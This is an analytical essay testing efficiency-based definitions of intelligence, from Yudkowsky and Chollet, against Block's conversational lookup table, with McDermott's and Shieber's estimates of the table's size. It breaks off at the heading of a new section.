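# Lookup tables, brute-force search and natural selection as tests of efficiency-based definitions of intelligence

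## Defining intelligence as optimization per unit of resources

Some researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as how much a system achieves relative to the resources it uses. By this definition, a chess program that finds strong moves after examining a few hundred positions is more intelligent than one that examines a few hundred million to find the same moves. The definition is appealing because it fits ordinary judgments and makes them possible, in principle, to calculate. Few people, for example, would call a thief clever for opening a safe by trying every combination.

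Efficiency-based definitions of intelligence are hard to apply to systems that behave intelligently, or reach very good outcomes, by using a lot of resources. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by retrieving every reply from an enormous lookup table of ready-made ones. Game programs look up solved positions in tables or search through millions of continuations. Natural selection produced the eye through countless failed organisms, and large machine-learning systems improve when their developers buy more computation. Whether the resources should count against such systems depends on how one measures the achievement, which resources one includes, and who or what used them.

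### Measuring the achievement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed a measure of achievement that applies to minds and mindless processes alike. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, begins with the set of all outcomes that could have come about and ranks them by the preferences of the system in question. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divides by the total number. The smaller the resulting share, the harder it would be to do as well by chance. Because the shares are usually tiny, he converts them into bits by taking a logarithm:

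optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a task has 1,024 possible outcomes and a system reaches the best one. Only 1 outcome in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the system has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If it had reached the second-best outcome, 2 in 1,024 would have been at least as good, and the score would be 9 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, so at 20 bits that share is about one in a million.

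The calculation needs a baseline, and the result depends on which one is chosen. Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore restates the formula with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing, and calculates how probable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would then have been. But someone has to supply that distribution. *How to measure optimisation power*, an earlier criticism, objected that nobody had said what "a million random tries" meant. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in *Optimization*, where he wrote that exact measurement is impossible outside small formal problems and that the formula serves as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate.

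A more serious limitation for this report is that the formula scores only the outcome a system reaches, not how it got there. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the formula gives the two presses very different scores. Toby, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, gave another example. A program must output 10 million binary digits, each the same as its neighbours. Only two strings qualify (all ones and all zeros), so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. Composing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song scores lower because far more strings qualify, yet it seems much harder.

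Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical digits only seems easy because the reader has already found the short program, without noticing any effort. It would be the harder target of the two for a searcher that could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no". This seems correct, and it also shows that the formula ignores how a system finds its target. Two systems can reach the same 9,999,999 bits, one by seeing the pattern and the other by trying candidates one by one, and get the same score. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, pointed out that if one ignores the time, the resources and the number of evaluations (candidate solutions tried and scored), the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every candidate.

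### Bringing in the cost

At the end of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as optimization power alone. He offers two ways to make "efficient" more precise.

The simpler method is to divide optimization power by the resources used. If two programs both achieve 10 bits, one after 100 evaluations and the other after 1,000, they score 0.1 and 0.01 bits per evaluation. Yudkowsky was responding to a suggestion that a machine's intelligence could be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought memory and processing power belonged in the denominator, since they are resources a system uses. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, later adopted this ratio as a working definition for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced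 AI.

The alternative is to ask how much prior cognitive optimization it would take to achieve the same result with equal or fewer resources. The more design work that would take, the more credit the original system deserves, so a system that a beginner could match in an afternoon deserves little. This measure is quite different from the quotient, though the two are often presented as interchangeable. The quotient counts the resources used against the system. The alternative treats the design work that a frugal solution would require as a sign of intelligence in the system that embodies it, so extensive design work need not lower the score and may even accompany a high one. The two measures disagree mostly in cases where somebody did a great deal of work in advance.

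The economist Robin Hanson immediately objected that simply dividing optimization by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" and gave an example that counts against it. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion floating-point operations (elementary calculations), and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their quotients are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. An 80-bit target is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so a random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to hit it, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

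The denominator must also combine memory, time and energy, which come in different units and need exchange rates before they can be added. If a mind gives up two units of processing for one unit of memory, an outside observer cannot easily tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind uses its processor badly. An economist could use market prices as the exchange rates, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, this leaves the problem of valuation to whoever sets the prices.

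He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. A system ranks above another if it achieves more with the same resources, or the same with less. When one system achieves more but also uses more, neither ranks above the other. This is sensible, but it makes the definition much less widely applicable, because some of the most interesting resource-heavy systems do outperform their more efficient rivals. Comparing them requires imagining the rival with the larger amount of resources, which is how Yudkowsky reaches his low opinion of natural selection.

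### Why "cross-domain", and what happens to raw power

A definition based on efficiency alone would count some very limited systems as highly intelligent. A bee builds hives efficiently and a beaver builds dams efficiently, but neither can do the other's job. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength. Yudkowsky added "cross-domain" to his definition to capture this difference, where a domain is a kind of task or environment in which a system can steer outcomes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was as limited as the bee and the beaver. It won by searching very large numbers of moves, but it had no abilities outside chess and could not have foreseen or prevented Kasparov stopping it by knocking it off the table.

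Generality is a separate requirement from low resource use. A system can use few resources but be narrow, like a pocket calculator, or be general but wasteful. When a system that uses many resources scores low, it is worth checking whether its resource use or its narrowness is responsible, because only a low score caused by resource use tests the efficiency part of the definition.

Yudkowsky also kept raw impact as a separate quantity, which optimization power measures without dividing by resources. If two equally intelligent parties compete, the one with more resources will usually win, and the definition of intelligence should not obscure this. A system with a low efficiency score can thus have any amount of power. In *Optimization* he applied this point to the dangers of AI, arguing that a machine that produced a sequence of actions fatal to humanity would be just as deadly even if a critic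 judged it "not really intelligent".

Ordinary speech, however, does not separate ability from efficiency so neatly. One commenter on the proposal described a supercomputer that reasons like a third-grader and a phone that reasons like a second-grader on a thousandth of the resources. Most people would say the supercomputer is more intelligent, but the phone would almost certainly have the higher quotient. A defender can answer that ordinary speech conflates ability with efficiency and that the definition improves on it. That may be right, but then the definition is a proposal for a better concept, and its agreement with intuition in other cases is not straightforward evidence for it.

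Another early objection was that the word "efficient" is redundant, because efficiency can be written into the goal. If the task is to find a good route before noon, a method that takes until midnight has failed, and its optimization power already reflects the failure. On this view, the definition only needs to add that the system can solve a range of different problems. The objection works well enough when the goal covers resource use, but when it doesn't, a system indifferent to waste would get full marks for exhaustive search. Nor would it help in comparing two systems with different preferences about time and energy, and Yudkowsky wanted a definition that allows such comparisons. A related remark in the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* is harder to dismiss. Something is a resource for an agent only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another, so what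 counts as a resource depends on what else the agent wants. Natural selection has no goals, and so no other use for the organisms it eliminates, which means that calling it wasteful applies a standard from outside.

### Related definitions, and Chollet's

Other definitions share the general idea but count different resources. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum describe it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers, beforehand, like an immense search space. Time is the only resource they count, and their definition is relative to the observers, since a space that looks immense to one person may look small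 to another who knows the trick. Legg and Hutter's own definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", includes breadth but doesn't count resources. This makes it a useful contrast to Yudkowsky's definition, because any difference in verdict between the two must be due to counting resources.

The most fully worked-out definition of the family comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He was responding to a habit in AI research of testing systems for skill at tasks that their developers know in advance. Developers can buy any level of skill at such a task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, and the purchase shows little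 about the system's ability to cope with anything else. In outline his formula is

intelligence = average, over a range of tasks, of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

with a further weight for how much one values each task. To give the other terms a common scale, Chollet considers the shortest program that would solve the task and measures its length. Priors are the share of that solution which the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that training supplies, counted only when it is new to the learner, and expressed as a fraction of the same length. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that remains unexplained even given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training.

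Suppose two learners both start with a tenth of the solution and reach the same skill on tasks of equal generalization difficulty. One needs experience worth 0.4 and the other needs 0.9. Adding the 0.1 they started with gives denominators of 0.5 and 1.0, so the first learner scores twice as high. A system that could already perform the task before training would score close to zero, because the generalization difficulty in its numerator would be close to zero.

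Chollet's formula contains no term for computation, time or energy, so a learner that ran a warehouse of computers for a year on three examples would score as well as one that learned the same thing from the same examples in a second. Memory itself also barely affects the score, because priors include only knowledge relevant to the task. Chollet lists computation, time and energy as forms of efficiency that one might add, but considers efficiency with information the most useful for guiding research. Yudkowsky's quotient and Chollet's formula are both efficiency-based definitions, but the same system can be efficient by one and inefficient by the other.

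Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. One of its speakers also asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means, a fair question for every efficiency-based definition.

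### Which costs, and whose

Most of the systems in dispute use resources both before they act and while they act. Writing, searching, training or evolution uses resources beforehand, and the system then uses time, memory and energy each time it acts. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, while the machine had to work through each game afresh.

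A definition based only on "resources used" leaves open whether to count the resources for building a system, running it, or both, and the choice can reverse a verdict on its efficiency. Suppose a system takes one million units to build and one unit per action to run. If we count only the running, it is very efficient. If we also count the building and the system acts only once, that action uses 1,000,001 units. If it acts a million times and we spread the building resources over all its actions (accountants call this amortization), each action uses two units. The system itself is the same in the last two cases. Its efficiency has improved about 500,000-fold because its owners used it more often, and it would be strange to conclude that its intelligence had improved as well.

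A similar ambiguity is whether the system being measured is the maker, meaning the process that builds something, or the product it builds. It is easy to attribute the achievements or resource use of one to the other. Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers, but it could not have written a chess program. Chollet's definition separates maker from product. He calls a procedure for training neural networks an "intelligent system" and the frozen network it produces a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition applies to both makers and products. A finished network that plays superbly and takes few resources to run would score well on his quotient within its domain, but it does not qualify as intelligent under Chollet's definition.

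### What a low score would mean

The word "intelligent" is also ambiguous in a way that affects every case. People use it to compare beings who both think, as when they call one student more intelligent than another, and to ask whether something, such as a machine, is intelligent at all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explicitly limits the word to the second sense, meaning something like having thought or reason.

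Yudkowsky's quotient and Chollet's formula measure degrees of intelligence, so they apply most directly to the comparative sense. Neither a low score nor a high one settles whether a system thinks. A person who needed a week to compose each sentence would be a very inefficient conversationalist but would be thinking the whole time, and a pocket calculator's extreme efficiency at multiplication does not show that it thinks. Judging from efficiency whether a system is intelligent in Block's sense requires an extra premise, for example that a system thinks only if its resource use stays below some limit. Block considers an amendment along these lines and regards it as ad hoc. He also observes that adopting it would concede his main point, because it would make intelligence depend on how a system processes information and not on its behaviour alone.

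Lookup tables, brute-force search and natural selection each raise three questions for an efficiency-based definition of intelligence. What score does the system receive, once one has specified the achievement, the resources counted and whether the maker or the product is being assessed? Is that score correct? And is it correct for the right reason? The third question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an examiner gives a low mark to a student who copied every answer, but does so because the student wrote slowly. The mark is fair, but the reasoning is bad, because a student who copied faster would pass. One can test an efficiency-based definition in the same way, by holding a system's method fixed, imagining that its resources become plentiful or that it runs fast, and considering whether its score ought to change.

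## Block's lookup table and the memory it would need

Block invented his lookup table to refute a definition of intelligence that ignores how a system works and what resources it uses. The definition grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Others turned it into a theory of intelligence, which held that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

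Block improved the theory before attacking it. He removed the human judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced against a machine with an odd style, and assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible". He also based the theory on the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not a system exercises it, so a paralysed person or a clever person playing dumb still counts as intelligent. Block's machine has this capacity for any conversation of up to an hour, but he thinks it has no intelligence.

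### How the machine works

People could type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour, because English has finitely many words. Block imagines a large team of programmers who pick out the sequences that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, and record them all on tape. The programmers have to be fairly permissive, because nonsense is a sensible reply if the judge asks to hear some.

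After that, the machine only has to search and copy. Suppose the judge opens with sentence A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers would probably have to keep a particular character in mind, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

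Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply they add a branch for each thing the judge might say next, write one reply to each of those remarks, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine starts at the top and follows the branch that matches what the judge types. The tree needs far less memory than a list, because a list repeats an opening remark in every conversation that starts with it and may hold many alternative replies to the same remark. Block considers the two versions equally unintelligent.

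McDermott (2013) pointed out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the replies would also need timings. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal the machine. Each entry must therefore include a schedule for typing its characters.

The idea that Block developed into a full argument is older than his paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) traces it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1956 they wrote that a machine could in principle hold a ready-made response to every input it might receive. If its designers chose the responses well, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, but Shannon and McCarthy did not believe it would fit the ordinary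 concept. They thought a better definition would have to mention how a machine arrives at its responses.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Since it can reply sensibly to anything, that ability cannot be enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He does not require the processing to resemble ours. If we got to know Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their brains worked differently. Block claims only that the kind of processing in his machine cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

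Block thinks the argument also applies beyond conversation. Human senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, and a being whose eyes sent its brain a series of grainy black-and-white pictures could still be intelligent. There are finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle catalogue them and build a robot that acted like a person in every situation by looking up its movements. McDermott observes that the robot's table would be many orders of magnitude larger than the one for conversation, since it would have to cover everything that could physically happen nearby, such as a jet flying overhead.

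Block thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more, but he does not think he has to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better definition. That is fair as a refutation, but it does not fully explain why the machine is unintelligent. An efficiency-based definition could offer an explanation, which is that perhaps the machine is unintelligent because it needs an absurd amount of memory.

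### How large the table would be

Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense (a number he calls "utterly arbitrary") and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. If each of the 100 can be any of the 10¹⁵, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

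The tree is smaller than the list because only the judge's remarks multiply the branches. If the judge speaks 50 times and the programmers supply one reply each time, the tree ends in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. That is the square root of Block's figure for the list, but still far too large to store.

McDermott's estimate is much higher. He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, which allows about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ different strings, nearly all of them gibberish. He reduces the number by requiring the judge to use mainly the 10,000 most common English words, with a small allowance for new words and punctuation. This leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. He gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length (around 10⁻³⁵ metres) is the scale at which current physics can no longer describe space. The observable universe therefore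 could not hold the replies to every possible first message, even at one reply per cubic Planck length.

For a conversation of 50 exchanges, McDermott gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. His own figures multiply to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, since the exponent should be 367 times 50, or 18,350. The printed total is too small by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰, which is larger than Block's entire tree, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

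The two estimates are so far apart mainly because Block counts 20-word sentences that make sense, while McDermott counts messages of up to 85 words, including many that make no sense. McDermott's approach fits the definition being challenged better, since the machine must handle whatever the judge types, but Block's is probably closer to what a judge would actually say. On either estimate, the table would be vastly larger than any neural network.

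An efficiency-based definition gives such a machine a very low score if it counts memory. Suppose that one candidate reply in a thousand is sensible, so that each sensible reply represents about 10 bits of optimization power and 50 of them represent 500 bits. Dividing 500 by 10⁷⁵⁰ stored replies gives practically zero. But the machine does very little processing. With a sorted index, it can find the right branch among 10¹⁵ in about 50 yes-or-no comparisons, or 2,500 for the whole conversation, which gives a score of 0.2 bits per comparison. A human brain could not come close, because it performs an enormous number of elementary operations every second. The table therefore ranks among the worst possible conversationalists or among the best, depending on how heavily the definition weights memory relative to processing.

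Block's reply to the complaint about size makes this dependence awkward. He says that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a theory of what intelligence is, and such a theory has to hold in imaginary cases too. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, a given space could store unlimited information, and the tapes could fit inside something the size of a human head. If he is right, and memory there requires almost no resources, the machine would get an excellent score while still copying out recorded replies as before. If Block is also right that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, its original low score was correct for the wrong reason, since it reflected the resources the memory required rather than how the machine produced its replies.

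Chollet's formula, which counts information and ignores computation, does better on this test. The table already contains the solution to every conversational task it can perform, so it has nothing left to generalize, and its score is close to zero however cheap memory becomes. This is much closer to Block's complaint. Counting the right resource may therefore matter more than counting resources in general.

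### Requiring intelligence to avert exponential growth

The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought resources into the definition in a different way. In a passage that Block quotes, they describe the task of intelligence as "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". In exponential growth, each added step of a task multiplies the resources needed, so if one more step requires 10 times the resources, three more require 1,000 times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the objection to Block at a conference in 1978 and said that he accepted an amended theory, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by means that avert exponential explosion. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek later made a related proposal, that a program should have to be reasonably small as well as pass the test, so that it must compress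 its information about the world.

The amendment seems to exclude the lookup table, because the table grows exponentially. On Block's figures, each further question multiplies the number of branches by 10¹⁵. Block's first response was that Dennett had given up the theory he was trying to save. Whether a system avoids exponential growth depends on its internal workings. The amended theory is therefore a form of psychologism, since two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation and only one of them count as intelligent.

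He is right about this, but it only matters to a behaviourist. Someone who judges systems by achievement relative to resources has never claimed that behaviour is all that counts. The concession is also fairly small, because one can know how much memory and time a system needs without knowing anything else about its processing, just as one can know how much electricity a factory uses without knowing what it makes. Under Dennett's amendment, the amount of processing and storage matters, but one could accept that without agreeing with Block that the kind matters.

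Block next poses a dilemma about the word "avert". If it means postponing exponential growth for long enough, a system may use methods whose resource requirements eventually grow exponentially, provided it has enough resources for the tasks it actually faces. Block argues that his machine may pass on this reading. If "avert" means avoiding such methods altogether, he argues that human beings may fail.

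Block looks for ways to shrink his machine to show that it could postpone the explosion. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words. They could also use the tree instead of the list, and settle for human-level performance, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. His final design is a hybrid machine that has relatively few trees and otherwise relies on tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and responding with stock phrases. People responded to it surprisingly well, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

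These savings are not nearly enough for a machine that relies on its table alone. Even if Basic English reduced the judge's options to a million sentences per turn, 50 turns would still produce 10³⁰⁰ branches. With Block's original 10¹⁵, the tree passes 10²⁰⁰ branches at the fourteenth question, about a quarter of an hour into the conversation. The hybrid might be feasible, but it would no longer be a lookup table. McDermott illustrates this with a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs separate subtrees for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name the judge might have given. A program could instead store the name in a variable and use one subtree for all of them, but keeping track of a fact and applying it later is ordinary programming, which begins to replace lookup. McDermott adds that nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking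 the tree significantly without solving hard research problems about language and knowledge.

If "avert" means "postpone", the amendment excludes the pure table in the world as we know it but would admit the same table in a world where much more memory was available. Block can still object that the machine would be no more intelligent in that world than in ours.

The other half of the dilemma is more convincing. Human thinking may well rely on methods that need exponentially more computation, or worse, as problems grow, and that work only because most everyday problems are small. Someone planning a day's errands might compare every possible order. Four errands have only 24 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. A person who planned this way could not manage ten errands, but nobody would conclude that they weren't thinking when they planned four. Block says only that our minds may work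 like this. Whether they do is an empirical question, and a definition of intelligence should not require us to answer it before we can call ourselves intelligent.

Resource normalization does not face this dilemma because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Suppose a person's resource use doubles every ten exchanges. After 50 exchanges it has grown 32-fold, while the table has grown by a factor of 10⁷⁵⁰. Both grow exponentially, but the quotient distinguishes them without requiring a choice between "postpone" and "avoid". The weakness of resource normalization is that it does not specify when a system begins to think, which is what Block wanted to know.

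Elsewhere in his paper, Block imagines an objector who says that people, if they never died, got bored or ran out of memory, could keep up a conversation forever, whereas any given table must come to an end. Block agrees, but replies that describing this idealized person requires talking about mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist is not allowed to do. Supporters of efficiency-based definitions have no such restriction, and they can compare the resources required. To go from one hour of conversation to two, a person needs another hour, while the programmers need to square the number of branches in their tree, from 10⁷⁵⁰ to 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

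### Machines that simulate a person

Block also calls the amendment ad hoc. He thinks its only purpose is to exclude his counterexample, so there is no guarantee that it will exclude others. He then tries to provide some that it doesn't exclude.

The first is a computer that simulates you by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It starts with their positions, velocities and charges, and works out how the light from your screen will eventually affect your typing fingers. The second does the same with your neurons, using a future neurological theory. The third uses a theory of your psychology and a description of your current mental state. Any of them could control a robot that behaved just as you would. All three solve the same equations repeatedly instead of storing ready-made replies, so a conversation twice as long should take about twice as much computation. Block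 concedes that the particle simulator may be physically impossible, but if these machines work at all, they satisfy Dennett's condition even if "avert" means "avoid".

Block says that the simulators are "arguably" unintelligent, and that this part of his case is incomplete. He argues that they manipulate descriptions of your thinking, which is not obviously the same as thinking. He asks the reader to replace the computer in the robot's head with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out from the manual what sound you would make. The robot says "Heraclitus", though nobody inside it has understood the question or the answer.

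This part of the case is much weaker than the lookup table. Block warns in a footnote that intuitions about such examples are easy to manipulate. He cites the philosopher William Lycan, who imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a real brain, where nothing in sight would look like thinking either. Shieber found Block's claim hard to distinguish in spirit from John Searle's view that no machine can think merely by manipulating symbols. Block had argued against Searle's view. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that the claim went too far, although its hedges might make it literally true.

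Whether or not the three simulators think, they show the difference between how fast a resource requirement grows and how large it is. Dennett's condition concerns only growth, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The quotient also depends on size, which differs greatly among the three. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and a human body has roughly 10²⁸ atoms. The particle simulator would therefore track about 10¹⁷ times as many components as the neuron simulator, and it would also have to update them far more often. The psychological simulator would presumably need the fewest resources. Since all three produce the same replies, their optimization power is equal, and their scores differ by at least 17 orders of magnitude because they simulate you at different levels of detail. Even the particle simulator would need only a tiny fraction of the resources that the lookup table needs.

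This ranking is quite reasonable for engineering solutions but hard to defend as a ranking of intelligence. If simulating your thoughts is a way of thinking them, all three machines have exactly your thoughts and ought to be as intelligent as you. If it isn't, none of them thinks, and a good score for the psychological simulator would be misleading. Faster hardware would also raise all the scores without changing how the machines arrive at "Heraclitus".

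A supporter of the quotient might answer that it should apply to the simulated person, not to the computer running the simulation. If you would consider two or three philosophers before choosing one, the simulated you considers the same two or three, however many particles the computer has to track. The simulators would then all receive your score, which seems a better result. But separating the person's computation from the computer's requires looking at how the processing is organized, which Block had already argued is what matters. Chollet's formula gives the same result more simply, because it ignores computation, and the simulators start with your knowledge and learn what you would learn from the same experience.

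### How short a conversation exposes a table

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible, and therefore that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks the test can provide extremely strong evidence that a machine is not a lookup table, if the machine has to exist in our universe. This may be all Turing needed. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing claimed only that whatever does well in the test actually thinks, and a table that could never exist is no counterexample.

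Shieber begins by rewriting Dennett's amendment. In what he calls the compact conception, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He restricts storage rather than search because Block's machine is exponentially large but can find a reply quickly. He also denies that the condition is ad hoc, arguing that the machine bothers people because it has memorized everything, and that ruling out exponential storage is a precise way to rule out memorizing.

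A judge who sees only the replies must establish that the machine has a general capacity, and did not just happen to do well on the questions asked, and that its storage is compact. For the first, Shieber borrows the interactive proof from computer science, a series of questions that convinces the questioner of something, with a chance of error that the questioner can calculate and make as small as they like. For example, suppose someone claims to be able to tell two very complicated networks apart. You secretly choose one, scramble its layout, and ask which it was. If the two networks have the same structure, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ.

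Testing for a general capacity is more like throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Shieber counts a machine as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least 50% of all possible sequences of remarks, and he requires it to reply sensibly to at least 75% of the k sequences that the judge tries. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then below

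e^(−k/16)

With 100 sequences, the limit is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, as he had in his short summary of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million. He says that testing as many machines as there are people on Earth should produce no false positives, but for eight billion machines tested with 300 sequences each, the formula allows for nearly 60. The mistake is harmless, because the judge would need only about 370 sequences to get below 1 in 10¹⁰.

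A more important assumption behind the formula is that the judge draws sequences at random, each independently of the others. Real judges are more predictable. Many will begin by talking about the weather, so a table that covered only popular topics would do better with them than its coverage would suggest. Shieber insists that the test must allow any question on any topic, and he notes that a judge who adapts to earlier answers can in theory reduce the error much further. An alert judge would soon find something unusual to say, but the guarantee depends on the judge doing so.

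Sampling also helps determine how much storage the table needs. If the programmers knew the judge's sequences in advance, they could use a small table that stored replies only to those. Otherwise, the table must cover a large fraction of all possible sequences. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and so does any fixed fraction of that number. The table must therefore grow exponentially with the length of the test, and at some length it would be too large to physically exist.

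Shieber calculates this length from the storage capacity of the universe. He assumes that each cubic Planck length could store one bit, which gives about 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He takes the universe to be about 15 billion years old, which limits the volume that could affect a given place to about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Multiplying this volume by the storage density gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous.

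Shieber then needs to know how quickly the number of possible conversations grows with length. Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, 670 characters are enough to exhaust the storage. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at 200 words a minute. Strictly, only the judge's words multiply the branches, so if the two sides talk equally, the conversation can last about twice as long. This growth is faster than Block's figures imply. At one bit per character, there are about 10³⁰ plausible 20-word sentences, rather than 10¹⁵, and the table exceeds the universe's storage after about seven of them.

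The result depends little on the size of the store. Ten times as much storage adds only three or four characters, or about a fifth of a second of speech. If Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the critical length would rise to about 800 words, which still takes less than five minutes to say. The real capacity is probably much lower than he assumes, because work on quantum gravity suggests that the information in a region depends on its surface area and not its volume, which reduces the total to around 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber points out that this limit applies even if matter is infinitely divisible, so Block was wrong to think that contemporary physics might allow his tapes to fit inside a head.

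The calculations accompanying a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), reduce the time further. A store the size of the universe could sustain about 37 seconds of conversation if its size caused no delay. But signals cannot travel faster than light, and a reply from the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. Once Shieber requires the signals to arrive within the time of the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. Both figures assume one bit per cubic Planck length. For a store with a radius of one mile and a density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is about 5.6 seconds, or roughly 19 words. The speed of light also undermines the table's earlier excellent score for processing, because making few comparisons is of little use if most of the entries are too far away to consult.

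Shieber claims to have shown that Block's argument does not defeat the Turing test as a criterion of intelligence, provided one accepts a minute chance of error and a very weak assumption about physics. He does not claim to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and he says explicitly that some other argument against it might succeed. A machine that passes is almost certainly not a lookup table, but concluding that it is intelligent also requires the compact conception, which is a premise of his argument.

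There are at least two reasons to hesitate over that step. First, the simulators satisfy the compact conception because they need no exponentially growing store, so anyone who still shares Block's original doubts about them will reject that conception. Second, the conception sets no limit on time. A program with a small memory that found each reply by an exponentially long search would also satisfy it, even though Newell and Simon's remark was about search. One could presumably add a similar physical limit on running time, but Shieber's argument uses only the limit on storage.

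Shieber gives an even simpler program that can fool a judge while using little memory. The six-line program takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges receive intelligent replies for as long as they talk. He uses the program to show that two simultaneous tests may provide no more evidence than one, or none at all. Unless the measure of efficiency counts the judges' thinking, the program also scores very well on it, because it stores and calculates almost nothing.

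## Who or what did the work of filling the table

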